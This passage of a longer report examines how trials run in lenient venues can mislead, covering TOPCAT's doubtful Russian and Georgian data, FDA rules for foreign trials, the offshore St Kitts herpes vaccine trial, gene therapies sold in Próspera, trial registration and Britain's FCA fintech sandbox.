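The proposal would reduce the need for drones to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing, but it would rely on those aircraft's pilots to spot and avoid small drones. The FAA's partnership flights offer little evidence of how well that would work, because nearly all had an observer on the ground. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that BEYOND's second phase will study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The phase runs until 2029, so much of its evidence will arrive after the final rule is due.

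## A heart-failure trial run largely in Russia and Georgia

Companies routinely test medicines in several countries, so drug regulators, unlike the FAA, need general rules for foreign evidence. TOPCAT, a heart-failure trial, shows how much the choice of countries can change a result, even when every clinic is supposed to follow the same plan.

TOPCAT compared spironolactone, an old and very cheap drug, with a placebo in 3,445 people who had heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, a condition in which the heart pumps with normal strength but does not fill properly. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for the trial, which enrolled 1,678 patients in Russia and Georgia and 1,767 in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Argentina.

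The documented reason for this mix is slow recruitment. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Disparities*, which summarises a review of the safety board's records, the trial started behind schedule and then enrolled patients quickly in Russia and Georgia, where the data turned out to be poor. The 45 sites there enrolled about 37 patients each, while the 188 sites in the Americas averaged nine. It is less clear why the organisers chose those two countries, but nothing suggests that they wanted to avoid a regulator.

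### The result in each region

The trial counted deaths from cardiovascular causes, cardiac arrests that patients survived, and hospital stays for heart failure. A hazard ratio compares how quickly these events occur in two groups, so 0.89 means patients on the drug had them at 89 percent of the placebo rate. The 95 percent interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The ratios come from *Detection and Management of Geographic Disparities in the TOPCAT Trial*.

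| Patients | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 (0.77–1.04) | 11% fewer events, but anything from 23% fewer to 4% more would fit |
| Americas | 0.82 (0.69–0.98) | 18% fewer events, and at least a small benefit is likely |
| Russia and Georgia | 1.10 (0.79–1.51) | 10% more events, but a sizeable benefit or a serious harm would also fit |

The trial as a whole therefore failed to show a benefit, although the American half alone appeared to show one. This does not prove that the drug worked differently in the two regions. The interaction p-value, which tests for such a difference, was 0.12. If spironolactone had the same effect everywhere, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12 percent of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent before they take such a gap seriously.

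The Russian and Georgian result is also very imprecise. In a trial like this, precision depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Aldosterone Antagonism Revisited* (2014) reports that 522 patients had an event in the Americas and 149 in Russia and Georgia. Russia and Georgia therefore had nearly half of the patients but only 22 percent of the events. In a discussion published by NEJM (2014), the trial's leaders, Bertram Pitt and Marc Pfeffer, acknowledged that they had too few events in those two countries to detect an effect.

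### Patients who may not have had heart failure

The strongest evidence of a problem comes from the patients who took the placebo, since the drug can't have affected them. In the Americas, 31.8 percent of them had an event, compared with 8.4 percent in Russia and Georgia. The Russian and Georgian patients also stayed in the trial longer, so the yearly rates differ even more, with 12.6 events per 100 patients in the Americas and 2.3 in Russia and Georgia.

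Some difference between regions was to be expected. The Russian and Georgian patients had a median age of 66, against 72 in the Americas, and fewer had diabetes, though more had already had a heart attack. Doctors also differ in how readily they admit people to hospital. Kristensen, Køber and colleagues (2015) compared regions in two earlier trials of the same condition. After adjustment for patients' other risks, the rate of heart-failure admissions was 34 percent higher in the United States and Canada than in Eastern Europe and Russia in one trial, and 85 percent higher in the other. Death rates, however, differed little between regions.

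During the TOPCAT trial, 21.8 percent of patients in the Americas died, compared with 8.4 percent in Russia and Georgia, according to The Hospitalist's *TOPCAT reconsidered*. The Russian and Georgian patients died at about the same rate as the general population in their countries, which is hard to believe of people with serious heart failure.

The entry rules probably admitted some patients who did not have heart failure. A patient could qualify through a hospital stay for heart failure in the previous year, or through a blood test for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. The BNP test was initially unavailable in Russia and Georgia, so 89 percent of patients there qualified through a hospital stay, compared with 55 percent in the Americas. No central committee checked that heart failure had caused those stays. Breathlessness, tiredness and swollen legs have many other causes,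 so a doctor could easily have misdiagnosed heart failure in good faith.

In the Americas, patients who qualified for the trial through a hospital stay had events at nearly twice the rate of those who qualified through the blood test. In Russia and Georgia, both groups had the same low rate. BNP results that later became available from those two countries suggested mild heart failure or none.

### Patients who may not have taken the drug

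Spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, so average potassium should rise in a group taking it. In the Americas, it rose by 0.26 millimoles per litre more on the drug than on placebo, compared with 0.08 in Russia and Georgia. Blood pressure and kidney function also responded much less there.

The investigators later tested stored blood for canrenone, a substance the body makes from spironolactone. NEJM Journal Watch reports that samples taken after one year were available from 206 North American and 160 Russian patients. The key comparison includes only patients who were assigned the drug and said they were taking it. According to The Hospitalist's *More TOPCAT flaws back spironolactone’s HFpEF efficacy*, 20 of 66 Russian patients (30 percent) had no detectable canrenone, against 2 of 76 patients (3 percent) in the comparison group. *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, by de Denus,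 O’Meara and colleagues, makes clear that the comparison group came from the United States and Canada.

The samples are small, but so large a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The investigators had no such results from Georgia, so the suspicion that patients there also missed their pills rests on the weak potassium response and the low event rates.

If only 30 percent of patients missed their pills, that can't be the whole explanation. Had the other 70 percent taken full doses and responded like the American patients, average potassium should have risen by about 0.18, more than twice the actual rise. Perhaps many of the others took less than they reported. That would fit the finding that canrenone levels rose with the reported dose in the American patients but not in the Russian ones. But some patients in Russia and Georgia clearly did take the drug. Spironolactone can cause breast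 tenderness or breast growth in men, and 2.9 percent of patients on the drug there stopped early because of this, compared with 0.4 percent on placebo. The figures in the Americas were similar.

The trial's own records showed no sign of this and made the Russian and Georgian sites look better than those in the Americas. Staff monitored adherence by counting leftover pills, and after eight months they recorded that 7.3 percent of Russian and Georgian patients had stopped their assigned treatment, against 21.7 percent in the Americas.

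### What the safety board saw

The discrepancies were visible in the earliest data. An independent safety board received event rates for each country, noticed the low rates in Eastern Europe and recommended enrolling more patients in North America. By the end, 49 percent of patients still came from Russia and Georgia, and 43 percent came from North America.

The board did not specifically give the country figures to its colleagues on the steering committee, who ran the trial and needed them. According to the review of the board's records, doing so might have prompted earlier or firmer action. The figures would not have revealed which treatment was ahead, because a country's total event rate combines both treatments. Safety boards have good reason to keep that secret during a trial, since doctors who know it may treat patients differently.

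Limited funding also constrained oversight. When asked what oversight the trial's leaders had over the Russian and Georgian sites, Pfeffer said that the trial's public funding was inadequate for the kind of checking that companies do when they suspect a problem. A commercial sponsor might have noticed problems sooner, or at least been able to pay for more site visits.

### Was the regional split an excuse?

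A serious objection is that the investigators examined the regions in detail only after the trial had failed. A researcher who divides an unsuccessful trial by age, sex, country and illness will often find some group in which the drug seems to work, and the interaction p-value of 0.12 does little to rule that out here. The investigators had also spent years on the trial and presumably hoped that the drug worked.

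However, much of the evidence against the Russian and Georgian data does not depend on whether spironolactone worked. The low event rate on placebo would be just as strange if the drug had succeeded everywhere. Potassium, blood pressure and canrenone are separate measurements, and all three also cast doubt on the data. Judith Hochman, a cardiologist at New York University who discussed the analysis when Pfeffer presented it, repeated the usual warnings about late subgroup analyses but was persuaded largely by these physiological differences.

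These are good reasons to distrust the Russian and Georgian data, but weaker reasons to believe the American result, which comes from one half of a failed trial and has a confidence interval that nearly reaches 1, meaning no effect. Many cardiologists drew both conclusions. Barry Greenberg of the University of California, San Diego, for example, said he was strongly persuaded that the American data showed the drug worked.

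A new trial, SPIRIT-HF, has made that conclusion less secure. It assigned 730 patients in Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and France to spironolactone or placebo. Most had the same condition as the TOPCAT patients, and the rest had slightly weakened hearts. American College of Cardiology's *Study Finds No Significant Benefit of Spironolactone in HFpEF or HFmrEF* (2026) reports 12.7 events per 100 patient-years on the drug and 10.8 on placebo, which was not a statistically significant difference. Patients on spironolactone also had significantly more hospital stays overall. The researchers still found no significant benefit when they pooled their data with data from TOPCAT's American patients.

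SPIRIT-HF is far from decisive. The pandemic interrupted recruitment and clinic visits, and the trial stopped early with about half its planned number of patients, according to its funder, DZHK (2026). More than half of the patients assigned spironolactone stopped taking it, a problem similar to TOPCAT's, though this time the researchers knew about it. The American College of Cardiology's *Heart Failure Trials Featured at ACC.26* (2026) noted in April that a larger trial in Sweden and the United States, SPIRRIT-HFpEF, was still running.

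Evidence from a related drug, finerenone, is more encouraging. In ReachMD's *SPIRIT-HF* (2026), the Harvard cardiologist Muthu Vaduganathan says the FINEARTS trial conclusively showed that finerenone reduces cardiovascular events in these patients, but he warns against treating the two drugs as equivalent. Ricky Turgeon's *TOPCAT & FINEARTS-HF* gives a pooled hazard ratio of 0.87 (0.79–0.95) for the two trials, though most of the pooled patients come from the finerenone trial. That TOPCAT's poor data hid a real benefit looked probable in 2015 and is still plausible. After SPIRIT-HF, the safer claim is that the poor data would have hidden much of any benefit that existed.

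### Poor data can hide harms as well as benefits

Patients who don't take a drug, or don't have the disease, pull the measured effect towards zero. Suppose spironolactone prevents 18 percent of events in people who take it. If 30 percent of those assigned the drug never take it, the trial will measure a reduction of only about 13 percent. A sponsor seeking approval has no reason to want a smaller measured effect, so poor data from a lenient venue need not favour the sponsor.

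The same bias also makes side effects look smaller, which does help the sponsor. The main danger of spironolactone is too much potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm.

| Patients with high potassium at least once | Spironolactone | Placebo | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 25.2% | 8.9% | 16.3 |
| Russia and Georgia | 11.8% | 9.4% | 2.4 |
| Whole trial | 18.7% | 9.1% | 9.6 |

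An American doctor who relied on the figures for the whole trial would have underestimated the added risk by about two-fifths. Some trials aim only to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. If patients in both groups skip their assigned drug, the two drugs look alike, so a carelessly run trial can help the new drug win approval.

### What the FDA requires of foreign trials

The main American rule for recognizing foreign drug trials, 21 CFR 312.120, applies when a company tests a drug abroad without filing an Investigational New Drug application. The FDA will accept such a trial as support for approval if it was well designed and well conducted, followed good clinical practice, and is open to inspection where the agency considers it necessary. Good clinical practice is an international standard for running trials that includes review by an independent ethics committee and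 the informed consent of patients. The company must also describe the investigators' qualifications, the research facilities, how it monitored the trial and any payments to patients.

If a trial fails these conditions, the FDA won't accept it as support for a drug but will still examine the data. This is sensible, because even a badly run trial can reveal a danger.

A second regulation, 21 CFR 314.106, covers applications that rely only on foreign data. The data must apply to American patients and American medical practice, and the investigators must have recognised competence. The FDA must also either consider the data valid without an inspection or be able to check them. This rule directly addresses whether results transfer to the United States, while the first is mostly about how the trial is run.

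A trial with TOPCAT's faults could satisfy most of these conditions on paper. Local ethics boards approved TOPCAT, patients gave written consent, and pill counts suggested that they were taking the drug. An inspector who compared the trial's forms with a clinic's files might have questioned some diagnoses, but would probably not have discovered that patients were leaving untaken pills at home.

Inspections are also rare. The Office of Inspector General found that the FDA had inspected fewer than 1 percent of foreign trial sites for applications approved in 2008. The FDA said in May 2025 that it made about 3,000 foreign and 12,000 domestic inspections a year, but these newer totals are less informative because they include factories that make food, drugs and medical devices. In the same announcement, the agency promised more unannounced inspections of foreign factories, but not of trial sites.

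Even a well-chosen inspection usually comes late, because the FDA tends to visit trial sites after a company has applied for approval, when patients may have finished treatment years earlier. An inspector can then check the records but can't collect blood samples that were missed during treatment. Inspectors may also be unable to travel, as in March 2020, when the FDA postponed most foreign inspections because of the pandemic.

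### Sintilimab, a cancer drug tested only in China

In February 2022 the FDA asked its cancer-drug advisers about an application from Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent for approval of sintilimab, an immunotherapy for a common type of lung cancer. The application was based mainly on ORIENT-11, a trial of 397 patients, all in China. Patients who received sintilimab with chemotherapy went a median of 8.9 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.0 months for those who received a placebo with chemotherapy.

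The advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run further trials to show that the results applied to American patients. The following month, the FDA declined to approve the drug and recommended a trial in several countries.

Nobody needed to suspect the Chinese data to reach that decision. American doctors were already giving many such patients a similar immunotherapy, pembrolizumab, together with chemotherapy, and that combination had been shown to extend life. ORIENT-11 compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone, so American doctors could not use it to decide whether to switch. Its main measure was also the growth of the cancer, not survival. The same trial run in the United States would have faced both objections, although the companies might have struggled to find American patients willing to risk a placebo.

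There was a reasonable case for approving sintilimab. It belongs to a well-understood class of drugs, and Lilly had said it would charge less than its competitors. Another multinational trial would take years and might well confirm what most experts expected. But the FDA does not weigh price when it approves a drug, and the savings would not be worth it if sintilimab extended life less than the treatment it replaced.

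The FDA has been more flexible where American patients had fewer options. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, another immunotherapy developed in China, for cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. That cancer is rare in the United States and much more common in southern China. The main trial took place in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore, where researchers could find enough patients. The FDA applied the same rule for recognizing foreign trials as it had for sintilimab, but an equivalent American trial would have been much harder to run.

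### Comparing treatment effects between countries

Broader comparisons suggest that results vary with location, but not always in the direction that TOPCAT's did. Vickers and colleagues (1998), in *Do certain countries produce only positive results?*, counted how often published trials favoured the treatment under test. They found that 75 percent did so in England, 89 percent in Japan, 95 percent in Taiwan, 97 percent in Russia and the Soviet Union, and 99 percent in China. No set of honest trials should succeed 99 percent of the time unless researchers test only treatments they already know to work. The likeliest explanation is that failed trials went unpublished, though poor methods could produce the same pattern.

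Panagiotou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis (2013), in the *BMJ*, compared results from richer and poorer countries within 139 sets of trials, where each set had tested the same treatment and measured deaths. In 128 sets they found no significant difference. In the other 11, the treatment always looked better in the poorer countries. On average, the relative risk of death (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was more favourable in poorer countries by a factor of 1.12, with a confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.18. At that average, a treatment that cut the risk of death by 20 percent in richer countries would appear to cut it by about 29 percent in poorer ones.

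That average could mislead a regulator, but it doesn't measure dishonesty. Patients in poorer countries may be sicker or have worse alternative care, so a treatment has more room to help. Trials there may also be smaller, and small trials with disappointing results are more likely to go unpublished. The comparison can't separate these causes, and a country's income is only a rough guide to how strict its rules are.

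Sometimes the American results are the exception. PLATO, a trial of 18,624 patients published in 2009, compared the blood-thinning drug ticagrelor with an older one, clopidogrel. Overall, ticagrelor reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, with a hazard ratio of 0.84. Among the 1,413 American patients the ratio was 1.27, which favoured clopidogrel, though the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 1.75. One suggested explanation is that American doctors prescribed higher doses of aspirin, which may weaken ticagrelor's effect. The FDA approved the drug in 2011 with a warning against taking it with more than 100 milligrams of aspirin a day. Like TOPCAT's regional split, this explanation came after the results, and chance may account for much of the gap. If the aspirin explanation is right, the foreign data were sound and American prescribing caused the difference.

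### American policy since 2025

Recent American policy has focused on which countries are involved. In June 2025 the FDA said it was halting new trials that sent Americans' living cells to be genetically engineered in China and other countries it considered hostile. It cited concerns about patients' consent and the security of their genetic data, not the reliability of the trials' results. That September the *New York Times* reported on a draft executive order that would subject Chinese trial data to tougher FDA review and higher fees.

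Public funding has tightened too. In May 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the parent body of TOPCAT's funder, said it would stop issuing grants that passed money on to foreign partners until it had a better system for tracking the funds. Better tracking might help a future trial notice that a few distant clinics are enrolling a suspicious number of patients, but it would not pay for anyone to visit those clinics.

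Restrictions by country are a crude way to improve evidence. They might have kept TOPCAT out of Russia, but a ban on Chinese data would have excluded most of the evidence for toripalimab. A revised good clinical practice standard, E6(R3), which the FDA published in September 2025, addresses TOPCAT's faults more directly. Under it, sponsors should decide in advance which data matter most to a trial's conclusions and concentrate their checks there. It also encourages them to compare incoming data across sites from a central office. In TOPCAT, someone doing that could have spotted the low event rates without travelling to Russia and ordered the canrenone tests while there was still time to act on the results.

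## Medical experiments run outside drug regulators' review

Ethics boards and an independent safety board watched over TOPCAT's patients, but some developers go abroad to avoid that kind of review. In 2016 an American professor tested a live herpes vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts without review by the FDA or an ethics board. Companies have since tested and sold gene therapies in Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. A clinic there now also sells the herpes vaccine.

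### The herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts

William Halford, of Southern Illinois University, made a vaccine from a weakened herpes virus to suppress outbreaks in people already infected. He had cancer and thought FDA oversight would take years he might not have. According to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*, he tested the vaccine offshore after failing to get federal funding or the backing of an institutional review board, the ethics panel that reviews research on people.

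AJMC's *Senator Demands Answers After Rogue Vaccine Research Compromises Patient Safety* reports Halford's motive: the consent form said that he and his partners objected to the FDA's "one-size-fits-all approach" to drug approval. Agustín Fernández, a filmmaker who co-founded the company Rational Vaccines with Halford, hoped the trial would put political pressure on the agency.

From April to August 2016, Halford injected 20 people, mostly Americans, in a house on the island. Seventeen completed the planned course of three injections. Rational Vaccines announced in *First Ever Human Trial of a Live Attenuated Functioning Therapeutic Herpes Vaccine* (2016) that all 17 had found the vaccine more effective than antiviral drugs. On average, they reported about a third as many days with symptoms as when they were on those drugs.

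The trial had no control group, so the comparison depended on what participants remembered of earlier years. People tend to volunteer for a trial when their illness is at its worst, and genital herpes usually causes fewer outbreaks over time, so many participants would probably have improved anyway. They also knew they were getting the vaccine and badly wanted it to work. Nobody can tell how much of the threefold improvement the vaccine caused.

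The 17 out of 17 figure also leaves out people who stopped. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* draws on interviews with five participants. A web developer felt tired and heard ringing in his ears after his first injection, and did not go back after Halford blamed a cold. A woman from Colorado had numbness and a 30-day outbreak after her second injection. Halford suggested that a mosquito-borne virus was the cause and later removed her from the trial. The consent form promised a year of follow-up, but he stopped sending questionnaires to two participants who said he had dropped them. Someone who fell ill could therefore be missing from both the success rate and the safety record.

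The vaccine may not have caused these symptoms. But even if all 20 people had stayed well, the trial could not have ruled out a rate of harm as high as about 14 percent.

Rational Vaccines (2017) said in defense of the trial that participants had received a protocol in advance, with clear procedures for reporting side effects. That may be true, but the reports went to the vaccine's inventor, who part-owned the company and decided who stayed in the trial. The Colorado woman eventually reported her symptoms to the FDA herself, according to KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S.*

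Halford submitted a paper to *Future Virology*, which rejected it in December 2016, according to Caribbean News Service. One reviewer called it "partly a vision, partly science, and partly wishful thinking" and said the data showed neither safety nor efficacy. Four months later, the company nevertheless held a press conference to announce an investment pledge from a firm run by the billionaire Peter Thiel.

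Legal action came slowly and mostly concerned what Halford had done in the United States. The FDA said it had no jurisdiction over foreign trials that don't seek its approval, although it could act if someone exported an unapproved vaccine from the United States or injected people there. Halford had injected people in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013, and one St Kitts participant said he received booster shots in Springfield, Illinois, after the trial. Halford died in June 2017. That autumn his university, which had at first denied responsibility, admitted "serious noncompliance" to the federal government (Associated Press, 2017). In March 2018 three people, two of them from the St Kitts trial, sued the company (KFF Health News, *Participants In Rogue Herpes Vaccine Research Take Legal Action*). The FDA had opened a criminal investigation by April, according to four people who spoke to KFF Health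 News (*FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research*).

### Gene therapy in Próspera

A business runs Próspera under a Honduran law on special economic zones. According to The New Republic's *The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death*, a biotech company there can choose to follow common law, the regulations of a country in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), or rules it writes itself. The company doesn't need a regulator's approval, but it must buy insurance. It can sell a product once it has shown that the product is safe.

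Insurance is a plausible substitute for regulators' review, because an insurer that pays for injuries has a reason to ask for safety data. But only one firm sells the policies, and Próspera owns it. An insurer also has little reason to check whether a treatment works, since a harmless but ineffective injection leads to few claims.

The best-known company to use these rules is Minicircle, from Austin, Texas. It injects people with a plasmid, a ring of DNA, carrying the gene for follistatin, a protein that should help muscles grow. *Safety and Efficacy of an Injectable Follistatin Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans*, the company's entry in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, lists a 43-person trial running from August 2022 to August 2023. Participants took part for free at the Global Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (GARM), a clinic on Roatán. Customers now pay $25,000 or more.

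An outsider trying to judge the two products has roughly this to go on:

| | Herpes vaccine, St Kitts | Follistatin therapy, Próspera |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | None | No placebo group, only measurements before and after |
| Plan made in advance | The company says participants received one | GARM's own ethics board approved one |
| What the developer measured | Symptoms, as participants reported them | Muscle mass, bone density, follistatin in the blood and other markers |
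| Follow-up | One year promised, but Halford dropped some people | Results reported at three months |
| Side effects | Known mainly from interviews and a lawsuit | Participants could report them through an online form |
| Independent check | Journal reviewers rejected the paper | No peer-reviewed results by autumn 2025 |

Minicircle measured more than Halford did, and some of its measurements don't depend on anyone's memory. But outsiders have only the company's summary of them. One participant, a supporter who wrote about the trial in Fight Aging!'s *A Shabby Pop-Sci Article on the Minicircle Trial of Follistatin Gene Therapy* (2023), had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Another enthusiast gave himself follistatin gene therapy and published his results, which he found too noisy to interpret because follistatin levels may rise and fall naturally. A placebo group would have helped with that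 problem too. If 43 people had no serious injuries, that would rule out only serious-injury rates above about 7 percent.

Supporters of the zone argue that people die waiting for drugs because approval is slow. Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher whose work influenced Próspera's promoters, holds that patients have a right to accept the risk of taking an unapproved drug. This is a serious argument for access, but it doesn't justify selling a treatment without finding out whether it works, since a company could give people early access while still comparing some of them with a placebo group. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, points out that the FDA already lets developers choose the patients, the dose and the illness. A drug that can't beat a placebo under conditions its own developer picked is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

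Próspera's light rules have not yet produced much research. By March 2025 companies had completed only two trials at GARM. Politics is partly to blame. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court declared zones like Próspera unconstitutional, which scared off investors, and Próspera is suing the government for about $10.8 billion. But the zone also lacked laboratories and clinics. Ethan Perlstein, who founded a company working on rare diseases, decided against running studies there because he thought the FDA wouldn't accept the data.

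The companies have carried on. *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*, Minicircle's registry entry for its next trial, describes a study of 30 volunteers aged 50 to 80, again with no placebo, with a start date of December 16, 2025. Klotho is a protein that lengthened the lives of animals in some studies. A second company, Unlimited Bio, already sells a gene therapy in Próspera that Russia approved in 2011 for poor circulation in the legs. Unlimited markets it for hair and muscle growth. In December 2025 its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that he planned to start testing it together with follistatin in January and have data by April 2026. He also said he didn't believe American or European regulators would approve such therapies on human data from Próspera.

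### The herpes vaccine goes on sale

In February 2026 GARM began advertising a three-part herpes treatment. *Update on RVx*, from the British patient charity Herpes Viruses Association, identifies it as Rational Vaccines' product and gives the price as $9,000. A clinic in Munich charges €12,000 for it. Both were still offering the treatment in May, according to the charity's *Another update on getting the Rational Vaccine* (2026).

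GARM Clinic's *Three-phase treatment offers patients with HSV infections an alternative* (2026) says that hundreds of patients have received the treatment over 13 years, with 50 to 90 percent fewer outbreaks, but it cites no data. By its own account, the clinic is only 12 years old. In 2013, thirteen years before the announcement, Halford was injecting people in hotel rooms, so the clinic seems to be counting those injections as clinical experience.

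The claims about St Kitts have also grown. In 2016 the company said that days with symptoms had fallen about threefold. At a webinar in 2026, the charity heard that outbreaks in 17 participants had fallen from more than 24 a year to one or two, a drop of at least twelvefold. Both statements could be true, because days and outbreaks are different measures and the two comparisons may start from different points, but outsiders cannot check without a published dataset. The charity also heard that every patient had improved somewhat, which is hard to reconcile with what several participants told KFF Health News.

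### How medicine made trials harder to hide

Medicine tries to prevent hidden trials by making researchers announce each one in advance. Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor lists the trial's design, who can take part, and the *primary outcome* in a public registry. The primary outcome is the one measurement researchers will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Anyone can later check whether the researchers reported their results and whether the published paper features the outcome they declared.

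Congress mandated ClinicalTrials.gov in 1997, but at first the law covered only trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Leading medical journals put more pressure on sponsors to register by refusing to publish trials that started enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 without being registered. A 2007 American law also required sponsors of many trials to post their results, generally within a year of finishing the main measurements.

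Compliance with the results law has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020, *The Lancet*) used registry data up to September 2019 to examine 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 percent of the trials, and for 64 percent when late postings are included. Companies complied better than universities and hospitals. The researchers saw no sign of improvement and blamed weak enforcement.

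### What changed after heart trials had to register

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration matters. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the institute that later paid for TOPCAT. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards.

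Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Researchers who had not declared a main outcome could measure many outcomes and present the most favorable as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the declared outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose afterwards, they could have reported success in nearly half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate. Similarly, patients on spironolactone in TOPCAT had significantly fewer hospital stays for heart failure, but the investigators had declared a broader outcome and had to report a failure.

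However, every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall. They reject some alternatives with good reason. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparison drugs don't explain the fall. Publication bias is also unlikely, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because a new drug has less room to help patients who already take several effective ones. Another possible explanation is that the institute became much more involved in running its trials.

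The type of outcome also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes concerned intermediate measures such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. This can't be the main explanation, because successes still fell from about seven in 14 to one in 21 among the trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes.

Registration probably explains a good part of the change, though nobody knows how much. The finding also comes from publicly funded heart trials, whose investigators had less to gain from a positive result than a company selling its own product.

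### Developers who can do without journals and regulators

Trial registration works because most researchers need something from the journals and regulators that require it. University scientists need to publish, and drug companies need approval. Rational Vaccines, however, raised money without a publication and now has paying customers without approval from any major regulator.

Minicircle listed its follistatin trial in the registry, so outsiders can confirm that 43 people took part. But the US law that requires trials to report their results exempts phase 1 trials, the small early ones that mainly test safety, and Minicircle labeled its trial phase 1. If the company submits its data to the FDA, as it has said it will, the agency can ask for more. Until then, Minicircle can sell the therapy based on its own report.

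Once sales begin, a company may keep even the number of people treated secret, because customers are not trial participants. Herpes Viruses Association's *Rational Vaccine now available* (2026) encourages buyers to let the company collect their results anonymously. Buyers who feel better are presumably more likely to agree. Unlimited Bio has considered partly refunding customers who return after six months. This might reduce that bias, but the company would still have no untreated group for comparison.

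Developers may soon have less need to leave the United States. In May 2025 Montana passed a law allowing clinics to sell treatments that have passed phase 1 trials but lack FDA approval. One of the promoters of medical research in Próspera helped create the law. A company could sell a drug in Montana based on a trial whose results federal law does not require it to post.

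## Financial regulatory sandboxes and what regulators learned from them

A regulator can also create a lenient venue itself and supervise the firms that use it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) did this in 2016 by opening the first regulatory sandbox for firms with new financial products. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. A sandbox should produce better evidence than a trial in Próspera, because an official agrees to the plan, follows the test and reads the results. So far, however, outsiders have learned a fair amount about how sandboxes affect firms but very little about their effects on customers.

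### How the British sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) set out the sandbox's design. A firm applies by describing what it wants to test. The FCA considers whether the product is genuinely new, is likely to benefit consumers and needs a live test, and whether the firm has studied the rules and the risks. In the early years, the FCA admitted two groups of firms a year and gave each firm a case officer.

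The firm and the FCA then agree on the limits of the test, what to measure, what to report and how to protect customers. Most early participants were start-ups without a licence, so the FCA gave them a restricted one that capped how much business they could do. For firms that already had a licence, the FCA could waive a rule, explain how a rule applied, or promise not to take enforcement action over the test. It could not waive rules that came from European Union law, which then applied in Britain.

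The safeguards depend on the product. Some firms sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back, and the FCA often made them guarantee refunds if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the owner 95 percent of its value, and had to hold extra capital in case it couldn't find buyers. Every firm also needs a plan for ending the test early without hurting its customers.

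Tests usually lasted up to six months. The firm then sent the FCA a final report and decided whether to offer the product more widely. If it had a restricted licence, it first had to ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

### What the sandbox left out of the clinical trial

The idea of a regulatory sandbox came partly from medicine. In March 2015 the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's *FinTech Futures* proposed testing financial products on real customers in something like a clinical trial, with ethical approval, an agreed protocol, provisional licensing and close oversight by regulators. It mentioned phase 3 trials as a model. The FCA kept the provisional licence and the oversight but dropped or weakened most of the features that give outsiders reason to believe a trial's results.

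| | Typical phase 3 drug trial | FCA sandbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Researchers register it publicly before the first patient enrols | The firm and the FCA agree on it in private |
| Comparison group | Usually, with patients assigned at random | Not required |
| Ethics review | An independent committee | No separate committee |
| Informed consent | Required, with few exceptions | One of several possible safeguards |
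| Results | Often published, and many sponsors have a legal duty to post them | The firm sends a report to the FCA |

The FCA did not always require consent because it worried that cautious people would refuse to take part and that knowing about the test would change how the others behaved. It was willing to consider tests on customers who didn't know about them, if the safeguards were strong enough. Such tests are easier to defend for a payment app with guaranteed refunds than for a drug, because the firm can return lost money.

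It is harder to see why the FCA didn't ask for more comparison groups. An app can offer a new feature to half of its users at random, which costs much less than recruiting patients for a placebo group. At least one firm made a comparison and found that customers who used its savings tool saved significantly more than similar customers who did not, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). But the FCA did not publish the size of the difference or the number of customers.

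Some safeguards also make the results harder to interpret. When firms tested software that gives financial advice, the FCA usually had a qualified adviser check the output before customers could act on it. A clean record then depends on the adviser as well as the software, just as the record of Uber's test cars depended on their operators. A count of the adviser's corrections would show how the software performed alone, but the FCA's report doesn't include one.

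### The FCA's report on its first year

In the first two rounds of the FCA's sandbox, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were testing by October 2017. The other nine could not test, in some cases because they failed to secure a partner. Of the firms accepted in the first round, 75 percent completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were heading for a wider launch. At least 40 percent of the firms that completed testing had received investment during or after the test.

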